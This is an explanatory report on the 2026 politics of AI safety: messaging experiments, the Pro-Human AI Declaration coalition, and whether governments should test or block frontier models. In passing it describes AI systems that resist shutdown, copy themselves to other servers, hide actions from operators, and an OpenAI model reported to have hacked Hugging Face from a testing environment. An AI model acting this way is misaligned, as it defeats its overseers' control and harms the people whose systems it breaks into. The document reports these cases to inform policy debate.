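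Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still thought more likely than catastrophe. One experiment found a drop of 0.42 points, on a ten-point scale, in how serious people thought present harms would be. That result was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and a larger experiment found no drop.

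*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the study to argue that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The study gives less support to the title's stronger claim that one worry about AI usually adds to another. In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, but the effect was weaker and uncertain when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the experiment.

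Participants could also rate every danger as serious, but Congress has to decide which bill to debate first. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the findings as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether catastrophic warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

Warnings of catastrophe could also reduce people's confidence in safety testing. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans articles about extreme dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. Their views on losing control showed no clear change. This loss of confidence could weaken support for pre-release testing, or lead people to demand something stricter. But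 Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and had no comparison group for this result, so part of the drop may come from the change in questions.

### What recruits would settle for

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms people already recognise, then build support for broader safety rules. Their model is environmentalism, which brought together people worried about air quality, wildlife and energy supplies. Public anger over suicides involving chatbots could produce mandatory testing, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government could later apply all of these to more dangerous models.

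The opposing view is that people who join to protect jobs or children will be satisfied with laws about jobs or children. An age limit would satisfy a parent who wants chatbots to stop befriending her son, but it would not stop a laboratory from building a model that nobody can shut down. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans, and that the wider benefits will follow only if campaigners deliberately pursue them.

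Even a law that requires child-safety testing might do little to prevent loss of control. A child-safety test checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm or flirts with a twelve-year-old. A test for loss of control might check whether a model can copy itself to another server or hide its actions from its operators. The two tests require different experts and equipment, and a company could pass the first without anyone running the second.

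Some evidence supports the more hopeful view. Toscano and Stone found that 70 percent of voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent wanted them for a company whose system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent wanted them for incorrect help with schoolwork. So voters take a loss of control seriously when someone describes a particular disaster. The support for all six measures in the dial tests also suggests that people will accept rules against catastrophe even if they don't fear it.

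But people can support a measure without insisting on it. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic warning made people want the government to act but didn't clearly steer them towards any one policy. If voters are that flexible, the policy they get will depend largely on who writes the bill. In 2026, California's unions won a law requiring human review of dismissals, which wouldn't help anyone stop a dangerous frontier model.

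To decide between the two views, a researcher could randomly assign people to read about lost jobs, harm to children, a real incident of an AI system escaping control, or something unrelated. Everyone would then choose between two bills. One would protect workers and children and could pass this year. The other would add an off switch and tests for loss of control, but would face more opposition and might fail. The researcher would offer each person a way to write to a member of Congress, count the letters, and repeat the questions three months later.

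Everyone should also hear the case against regulation, as they would in a real campaign. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* was a small informal survey, and one reader noticed that adding counterarguments reversed the effect of the arguments for AI risk.

The study would have to be large. If about half the respondents choose each bill, an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two messages requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,570 people per message, where 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance. Detecting whether that difference is five points larger among white evangelicals than among union members would require about twice as many people per message in each group, or some 12,500 in all for just two messages. That is more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed in three countries.

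If the people who had read about jobs or children held out for the stronger bill as often as those who had read about the escape, campaigners could use whichever warning recruited the most people. If the jobs and children groups mostly took the quick compromise, a campaign concerned about loss of control would have to warn about it openly, even though that warning would attract fewer people.

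## Joint declarations: who signed, who stayed out and who organised them

In late January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to settle the text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. None of them knew beforehand who else would be there. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a group that included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, allies of Bernie Sanders and commentators loyal to Donald Trump.

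Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, sent the invitations after a meeting in Manhattan to test the idea. The institute hosted the event and wrote the declaration's preamble, but shared the drafting of the principles. *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report, names the Progressive Democrats of America, Johnnie Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the American Federation of Teachers among the drafters. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, worked on the text but could not get to New Orleans. According to Hardin, the drafters held several workshops before the New Orleans meeting, which ratified the result.

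All but about five of those present approved even the least popular principle, a 94 percent approval rate. But the institute had chosen the guests, and it deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings because of their size and money. The institute had included the industry in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles from its Asilomar conference. The New Orleans vote therefore shows that critics of the industry can agree with each other, but not that the companies could accept the principles.

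The meeting also drew many people who already worried about advanced AI. An online programme for it, published with a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, lists 100 people and their employers. Twelve worked for the Future of Life Institute and more than a dozen for other AI safety organisations, but only one for a labor body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The list may include people who did not come and omit some who did.

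Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed on certain points, including that AI alone should not run lethal weapons. Yet the finished text has no principle on autonomous weapons. The closest principle forbids designing AI systems that can control weapons of mass destruction, which would not cover a drone that picks its own targets. Another principle leaves humans free to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", so a general could delegate the decision to fire.

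### One demand, then thirty-three

The Future of Life Institute had published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon among the signers, along with the prince and Hinton, a pioneer of AI research. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

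The statement contains one demand and several reasons for it. Its short introduction mentions economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity, national-security risks and possible extinction, so each of the four groups can find its own fear there. This is close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

Even so, the signers understood the demand differently. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only "a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The Reverend Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". If scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, Russell would no longer object, but Moore still might. The two can work together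 until that happens, which could be a long time.

National security was well represented among the October signers, who included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Hardin's announcement names no union leader, but unions joined with the March declaration, whose 33 principles offer something to almost everyone.

| Concern | Principles that address it | Related demands missing from the text |
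|---|---|---|
| Family and faith | Protection of family, friendship and faith communities; a child's "right to grow"; no legal personhood for AI | A human decision before every killing |
| Work | Broadly shared prosperity; democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work | Collective bargaining; human review of dismissals |
| Privacy and liberty | Freedom of speech, religion and association; rights over personal data; no exploitation of data on mental states | Warrants for the data that agencies now buy |
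| National security | No AI control of weapons of mass destruction | Export controls; penalties for distilling American models |
| Human control | An off switch; limits on dangerous designs; independent review; a conditional ban on superintelligence | Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities before release |

Religious conservatives did best from the declaration, which contains most of what the Institute for Family Studies had been asking for on children, AI companions and legal personhood. National-security hawks got very little, since the principles do not mention China, chips or the theft of models. Civil libertarians, who fear the government at least as much as the companies, got a statement that AI must not curtail liberty but nothing about warrants or judges.

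Labor had to add its main demand, collective bargaining, separately. In a statement attached to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and affirms the five headings they are grouped under. It then repeats the federation's own eight priorities, with collective bargaining first, and warns against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable. The institute does not mention superintelligence in the statement, so a campaigner who cited it as a supporter of the ban would be relying on a general endorsement.

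Signatories to the version of the declaration dated at New Orleans "agree with the spirit of the following principles". This wording let a church and a union sign without arguing over 33 sentences, but it also means no signer has promised to support any particular one. Project Liberty Institute, a signer that campaigns on technology, also recorded a reservation about liability. The declaration's liability demands are among its harshest and include criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

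### What the principles on control would require

Four of the principles deal directly with alignment and oversight. The simplest is the off switch, which the declaration gives to "human operators", usually the company that built the system or the employer or agency that bought it. This would not help a worker or a protester whose complaint is about the operator.

The next principle would forbid designing AI systems so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. The word "designed" can be read in two ways. Developers train a model and then find out what it can do, so a company could truthfully say that it had never designed its model to resist shutdown, even if the model had learned to do so. A stricter reading would forbid any design that leaves such behaviour possible, but that might rule out many ordinary programming agents, because software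 that can rent a server and install programs on it may also be able to install a copy of itself. Anyone turning the principle into law would have to choose between these readings, and the signers have not said which they meant.

The most demanding principle would require highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" to be reviewed before development by an independent body with the authority to prohibit them. Unlike pre-release testers, the reviewers would have no model to test, so they would have to judge the company's plans for how much computing power to use, how much freedom to give the system, and how to stop it. They would miss any danger that appeared only during training, so they would probably need to review the system again later. Somebody would also have to decide which systems are obviously controllable, because a company that decided this for itself could avoid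 review altogether.

The declaration does require testing before deployment, but only of chatbots, and mainly for their effects on mental health.

The conditional ban on superintelligence repeats the October statement with one word changed. The October statement required scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", whereas the March version requires only consensus that it "can be". The drafters may have considered the change insignificant, but it weakens the condition. Under the March wording, a consensus that some careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely would satisfy the scientific condition for every laboratory. Neither text specifies who would measure scientific consensus or public support.

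Another relevant principle, outside this group, is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. For a large model, this would require better methods of explaining the model's behaviour, which is a central problem in safety research.

### The signature list

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had more than 40 supporting organisations when it appeared in March. By May it had 313, along with 908 individual signatures. The 908 may include duplicates, since one professor appears four times. More than a dozen of the individuals work or study at a single Brazilian university, and others include a bus driver, several employees of the Future of Life Institute, and a twelve-year-old boy "worried about our depressing future as a species". Anybody could apply to sign, so the total is weak evidence of American opinion, and the organisations and their leaders are better evidence.

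Faith groups and labor are both well represented. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association signed, as did Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, several rabbis and the editor of *New Polity*, a Catholic magazine. The labor signatories are the teachers' federation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. Nguyen's article first listed it as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later carried a correction.

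Civil libertarians signed mostly as individuals. They include Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which is behind the encrypted messaging app, and the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. The ACLU, EFF and CDT did not sign. Neither did four of the think tanks that most influence China and defence policy: the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Center for a New American Security, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Heritage Foundation. Susan Rice signed, but she no longer represents an institution.

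The organisations missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign. The New Orleans programme lists staff from the ACLU and Heritage, so at least those two probably knew about the project, but an organisation may sign only texts it helped to write, or may not have got round to signing. CDT was willing to join the unions' letter to Congress. Still, the list is not evidence that the leading civil-liberties groups or the main China-policy institutes support the declaration.

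The organisers kept companies out of the drafting, but one of the four people named at the top of the list is Mustafa Suleyman, a senior executive at Microsoft.

### Who convenes and who pays

The Future of Life Institute employs a liaison to faith groups and an organiser for outreach to labor. It commissioned the poll released with the declaration. Hardin reports that the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, the institute cannot endorse candidates. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, later helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations. The coalition's work includes developing campaign messages that move people "from concern to action".

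The organisers present the same text differently to different audiences. Ekō, which says the drafters asked for its help, invites people to sign *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as a protest against billionaires who are making themselves "even more filthy rich". Ekō also complains about energy and health-care bills, which the declaration never mentions. This might recruit progressives, but a conservative pastor who had signed to defend the family could be surprised by his fellow signatories.

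Americans for Responsible Innovation works with other parts of the alliance. It published religious leaders' letters to Congress, and its president signed the hawks' letters on chips. The organisation is not on the declaration's list of signatories, although its head of policy signed individually.

The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the former Republican campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, has a programme for clergy. Its draft web page, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, offers pastors a handbook of sermon ideas, an eight-week study course for small groups and a five-minute monthly digest. The Alliance tells them that joining involves no fundraising, political endorsement or public statement, and calls the programme "a coalition about human dignity, not a policy alignment". The page does not identify the programme's funders. Because a pastor can join privately and only read the digest, the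 number of members would be a poor measure of support for AI regulation.

Critics accuse donors of manufacturing such alliances. Their main example is Humans First, which held a meeting in a Manhattan church in March 2026 with organisers from the Trump and climate movements. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel attacked the group as a Trojan horse in an essay. He argued that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, had set it up to sell their views on AI to conservatives. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the essay during the meeting, and Musk passed it on.

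The accusation has some basis. An organiser told NBC News that the Center for AI Safety had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which the group would repay from donations. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traces early funding to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The article also repeats a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, that effective altruists have spent $5.9 billion in six years. But that total includes left-of-center political causes and many kinds of grants, so it doesn't show how much went to recruiting conservatives to worry about AI.

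A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First gave up on being bipartisan and became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original idea "just wasn't going to work" because the left and the right operate so differently. She said that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First had already separated from the center when she joined. Her account answers the charge that Moskovitz controls the group now, but it does not contradict the loan or the group's origins. The change can support either side of the argument. A donor might rebrand the group to appeal to conservatives, but a donor who could create alliances at will would presumably have kept this one together for longer than a month.

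The members' best defence is that they already held these views. Evangelicals published their objections to machines that usurp human responsibility in 2019, and the AFL-CIO's president was demanding a share of AI's benefits in 2023. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". Allen told NBC News that he had worked on the subject for years and that nobody could tell him what to say. A joint declaration also needs someone to arrange the meeting and write the first draft. Trade associations routinely do this for companies, and Kremer complains that AI companies are putting large sums into their own lobbying groups.

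This defence is convincing for children, jobs and human dignity, but less so for superintelligence. The AFL-CIO's own priorities left out loss of control both before and after New Orleans. Religious leaders have a doctrine that leads to the ban, and Moore and Kim had signed the October statement, but the Future of Life Institute organised that too. So the donors did not invent their partners' concerns, but they probably influenced which demands the partners signed. Some partners have done least on their own to pursue the demands that matter most to the donors.

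The reporter who covered the declaration's launch for NBC News held a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received funding from the Future of Life Institute. NBC News disclosed this and said neither organisation had any input into its reporting.

In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, defence scholar Benjamin Jensen argues that rich foundations preoccupied with a hypothetical rogue superintelligence distract legislators from biased algorithms, lost jobs and the erosion of human agency, and he praises the pope for putting these first. His complaint may be fair about congressional hearings, but it fits the declaration badly. Most of the 33 principles are about harms of the kind he lists, and an AI safety organisation spent its own money to publicise them even though they were other people's priorities.

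### Whether such allies make AI safer

Some people who fear superintelligence are wary of certain allies, particularly national conservatives, who want government to defend nation, family and faith against Silicon Valley. They object that these allies mostly want to limit where people use AI, not what companies build. If a state banned chatbots from its classrooms, for example, a developer would lose some customers but keep training its next model. National conservatives are also unlikely to support a global agreement with China on computing power, or to care much about technical research. And if their real grievance is that chatbots give left-leaning answers, they might lose interest once the answers matched their own views, or once their leader told them to.

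A good reply to this objection is that allies do not have to agree about everything. Safety research needs trained people and money, and it can proceed without Bannon's help. But researchers cannot pass laws by themselves, and in a closely divided Congress a few conservative votes may decide whether a bill passes. Bannon, Moore and Kim also all signed the October statement, which concerns restrictions on AI development and has nothing to do with classrooms.

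But the reply depends on their support lasting, and signing a declaration requires no sacrifice. Stronger evidence would be a conservative group that kept demanding limits on development after the White House asked it to stop, or a union that rejected a good law on dismissals because it did not cover frontier models. The alliance has also done little for safety research. The declaration would ban superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely, but none of its 33 principles calls for funding the research that might lead them to agree.

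## Should government be able to block a model's release?

Most people who warn about AI agree that companies should not be the only judges of whether their models are safe. They disagree about whether the government should be the judge, because some trust officials even less than executives.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into the control systems of power stations. A disclosure rule would require the company to publish its own test results, but it could still release the model. Under voluntary testing, the company could let government experts test the model before release, or decline. Mandatory testing would require it to let them, but it could still release the model after a bad result. In an independent audit, outsiders would check whether the company's tests were sound, whether it followed its own safety rules and how well it protected the model from theft. A damning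 report could drive away customers or help someone sue the company. Only a government approval rule would require the company to get someone else's permission to release the model.

### The Humans First letter

On Friday 15 May 2026, more than 60 supporters of Donald Trump sent him a letter asking for government testing and approval of potentially dangerous AI systems. Humans First, which had become a conservative group a few weeks earlier, organised the letter. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, about three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, which would be more than half. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies among the others. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute,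 an AI safety organisation, also signed.

Many pastors backed the letter, but the dangers it lists are close to those that worry national-security hawks. The signers wrote that frontier models could threaten cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections, biosecurity and the armed forces. They also complained that some companies had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes their conclusion that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves".

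They therefore asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. Bannon said the letter "takes us next level", according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*. The letter went further than the White House wanted. Even officials who favoured testing models had backed away from the idea of government approval.

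The signers compared powerful AI to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft, which it certifies. Nuclear controls limit who may possess a material, while certification allows anyone to sell an aircraft that meets published standards. Certification is closer to what the signers requested, but aircraft standards draw on a century of evidence about why planes crash. Nobody has comparable standards for frontier models, so an official deciding whether to approve one would have to rely much more on personal judgment.

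A week later the Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that 79 percent favoured government safety tests before release and 87 percent favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. It is odd that more respondents supported blocking than testing, since officials could hardly know which models to block without testing them. Perhaps the question about blocking assumed the threat was real, so respondents did not have to consider that an official might be mistaken or have a grudge. A pollster could learn more by asking half of a sample about giving Trump the power to block models and the other half about giving it to his successor.

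### What the White House did

The administration was already moving towards testing before the letter arrived. By early May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

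Officials had meanwhile spent weeks negotiating a much milder executive order. It would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national-security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. On 21 May, with technology executives already travelling to Washington for the signing, Trump postponed the order indefinitely. "I think it gets in the way," he told reporters, referring to America's lead over China.

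Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, had called Trump to object. So had David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March. Kahn relays a report that Sacks feared the voluntary scheme would work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. The pressure therefore came from one part of the industry against another. Sacks's second argument was about whom to trust with power, which also worries civil libertarians.

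Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, twelve days later. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to measure models' hacking ability with classified tests. The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify, even though the Humans First signers had worried about that kind of model.

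The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This was a limited victory for Sacks, because the disclaimer covers only that section and another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

The administration used one of those powers ten days later, on 12 June, when it issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. The journalist Mathew Ingram passes on the explanation that the company had no way to limit access to Americans, so the directive amounted to a ban. Anthropic shut down both models. The government cited a potential jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's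 New AI Model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

In less than two weeks, the government both disclaimed any new power to license models and forced one off the market. Officials already have something like the power to block a release, so it is misleading to ask only whether they should have it. Without a law made for the purpose, nobody can predict when they will use it.

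For the industry as a whole, however, the White House still relied on promises. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", which his allies had told him in May not to trust. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

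A federal task force began work in October by telling the companies to report dangerous incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed on a timetable with the task force. By 31 December each is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

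Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release several models before receiving a report. The standards are also internal, so an auditor might confirm that a company had met a standard that was too low. The accord provides some of the evaluation that the Humans First signers asked for, but not the government approval.

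### The civil-liberties case against approval

Six days after the June directive, EFF published *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, in which Noble and McSherry (2026) object to how the government chose its target. They say the administration minimised regulation for the industry but repeatedly singled out Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Other models with similar hacking abilities faced only the voluntary scheme. Kahn had noticed the same unequal treatment in May. Tests by OpenAI and a British government institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos, yet the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos and did not scrutinise OpenAI's expansion in the same way.

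Noble and McSherry see such treatment as a warning to every company to obey the government or expect similar sanctions. A general approval power would make such pressure easier to apply and harder to prove. An official who wanted to punish a critic could leave its application unanswered and say that the tests were taking longer than expected, without having to call the company a danger or invoke export law. In the Pentagon dispute, Emil Michael at least left a memorandum complaining about Anthropic's behaviour towards the press, which the company's lawyers could show to a judge. Michael is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines.

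Later events undercut Noble and McSherry's argument that finding flaws in software was "hardly a new feat" for a language model and that regulators should cut through the hype. The month after their article appeared, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, and in December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. But the complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on whether the models are dangerous. If Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict, the government should have restricted rivals that could do the same things.

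EFF's position has also shifted somewhat. In a paper with the heading "Regulate Uses, Not the Technology", EFF (2023) rejected the idea that AI needed regulation to avoid catastrophe. By 2026 its staff were criticising the administration for cutting back rules against AI-enabled attacks on government systems. They now ask for policy that responds to real risks and is "no more burdensome than necessary" to protect the public. This would allow some regulation of the most dangerous models, but probably wouldn't let officials approve or block releases at their own discretion.

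Libertarians made a related objection the day after the directive, when the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the decision was opaque and that nobody had expected it. A few scholars had warned that export law might apply to AI models, but the companies had not planned for it. A rule that people discover only when the government enforces it cannot make them more careful beforehand, so such surprises are bad for safety as well as liberty.

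#### Code as speech, and open models

The constitutional argument against requiring government approval is that it might be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech. FIRE (2026) and its allies had already argued, in their brief for Anthropic, that the First Amendment protects the design of a model. If it does, blocking a model's release looks like blocking the publication of a book.

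The closest precedent is a lawsuit over encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, challenged rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, partly because the rules gave officials too much discretion and included too few procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the question stayed open. But the panel's reasoning suggests that a licensing law with clear criteria and quick access to a judge might survive a similar challenge.

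The comparison with a book also has limits, because a reader has to act on what a book contains, whereas an AI agent can break into a hospital's network by itself. A court could protect a company's choices about the answers its model gives and still let the government regulate the model's actions. But answers and actions are hard to separate in practice because the same weights produce both.

Even a disclosure requirement, the mildest option, could be struck down in court. xAI is challenging a California law, AB 2013, that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. The judge left the law in force for now, but according to LawAI, a legal research group, he examined it more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules and saw a distinct possibility that xAI would eventually win.

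An approval requirement would be hardest on open models. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, which is the best reason to examine an open model before release. But it also means the official would get only one chance to decide and would have good reason to refuse, since people would blame him for a disaster but never notice the absence of a useful model. Many people also modify open models. If every modified version needed approval, a student who adapted a small model to a rare language would have to apply, but exempting all modified versions would let a developer obtain approval for a harmless version and leave others to restore its dangerous abilities. An American requirement would also not bind a Chinese developer who published weights abroad.

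### Designs for a limited power

In response to the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would have to restrain careless companies without letting vindictive officials abuse it, and most of the proposed safeguards address one of these risks better than the other.

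Independent auditors would take the technical judgment away from political appointees. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would require the largest developers to get audits from designated Independent Verification Organizations, according to Mintz. Illinois legislators also voted for annual audits. But whoever chooses the auditor could influence the result. A company that chooses its own, as in the White House timetable, could replace a strict auditor with a more agreeable one, while a federal office could drop an auditor who clears a company the president dislikes. Congress could reduce both risks by having companies pay into a common fund, assigning auditors by lot and protecting them from dismissal without cause. Auditors would only report their findings, so someone else would still have to decide whether a bad report should stop a release.

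Published criteria protect companies well against unequal treatment. If the government had announced a limit on hacking ability, Anthropic could have shown that a rival's model exceeded it too. Executive Order 14409 instead relies on a classified process, and hawks have a reasonable argument for keeping it secret. Publishing a full test for bioweapons could help people who want to build them, and a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. The government could publish the dangers it tests for and the score that triggers a block, keep the questions secret, and let judges with security clearances see them.

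Narrow triggers would limit the power to a few severe dangers, leaving most models and nearly all small developers alone. In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), proposed a wider review covering the ability to replicate and acquire resources, automated AI research, high-impact use inside the company, and "manipulation and influence operations". Testers can check whether a model copies itself to another computer. Manipulation is much harder to define, and an official might find it in a chatbot that persuades people to vote against the president. The "election integrity" category in the Humans First letter carries the same risk. Leaving out such categories would make the power safer for critics of the government, but it would miss some real harms. A short list could also miss dangers that nobody has foreseen.

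ARI's inclusion of internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its release. The Hugging Face incident began in a testing environment. In July, ARI (2026) published a letter that called it a clear warning and asked for a federal investigation supported by independent auditors. A power to block releases would not have prevented the incident. Officials or auditors would have had to inspect experiments inside the company, which would involve the state more in a developer's research than release approval does. But for people who mainly fear loss of control, the period before release may be the more dangerous one.

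Court review is the most direct protection against retaliation, if it is fast. Anthropic obtained a first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, but the full ruling took more than five months. A six-month block can ruin a model's commercial value even if the company wins. Congress could make every block expire after 30 days unless the government persuaded a judge to extend it. This would put the burden on officials, but a judge without technical training might defer to them whenever they mentioned national security. Other judges might allow the release of a dangerous model because the government had run out of time to prove its case.

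These safeguards would work better together. Auditors could give a judge evidence from outside the government, and published criteria would give her a standard for judging it. But they would do little for critics if Congress left the export-control route open, because an administration that lost under the new law could go back to the old one. The new law would have to be the only way to block a model, and it is hard to imagine the intelligence agencies accepting that.

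### The pause in cryptography research

Events in December showed how far informal control had already gone. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought it plausible that they could with enough computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. All three paused it, according to two people quoted in *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The NSA was also considering security clearances for researchers, limits on what customers could ask models to do, and a first look at significant findings.

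A supporter of blocking powers could call this a success. The danger was specific and serious, the request was narrow, and the companies seem to have complied without a long fight. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government should make such decisions. VandeHei, who also approves, adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

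That regime has none of the safeguards that would reassure a civil libertarian. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because breaking codes is part of its job, and it has kept a flaw secret for its own use before, the one exploited by its EternalBlue tool. If the agency saw every new weakness in encryption first, it could have the weakness repaired or keep it to exploit, and under a secret process the public would not know which it had chosen.

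## Should the United States slow down while China competes?

Fear of China was one reason for the pause in cryptography research, but in the debate about AI development as a whole it is more often a reason to continue.

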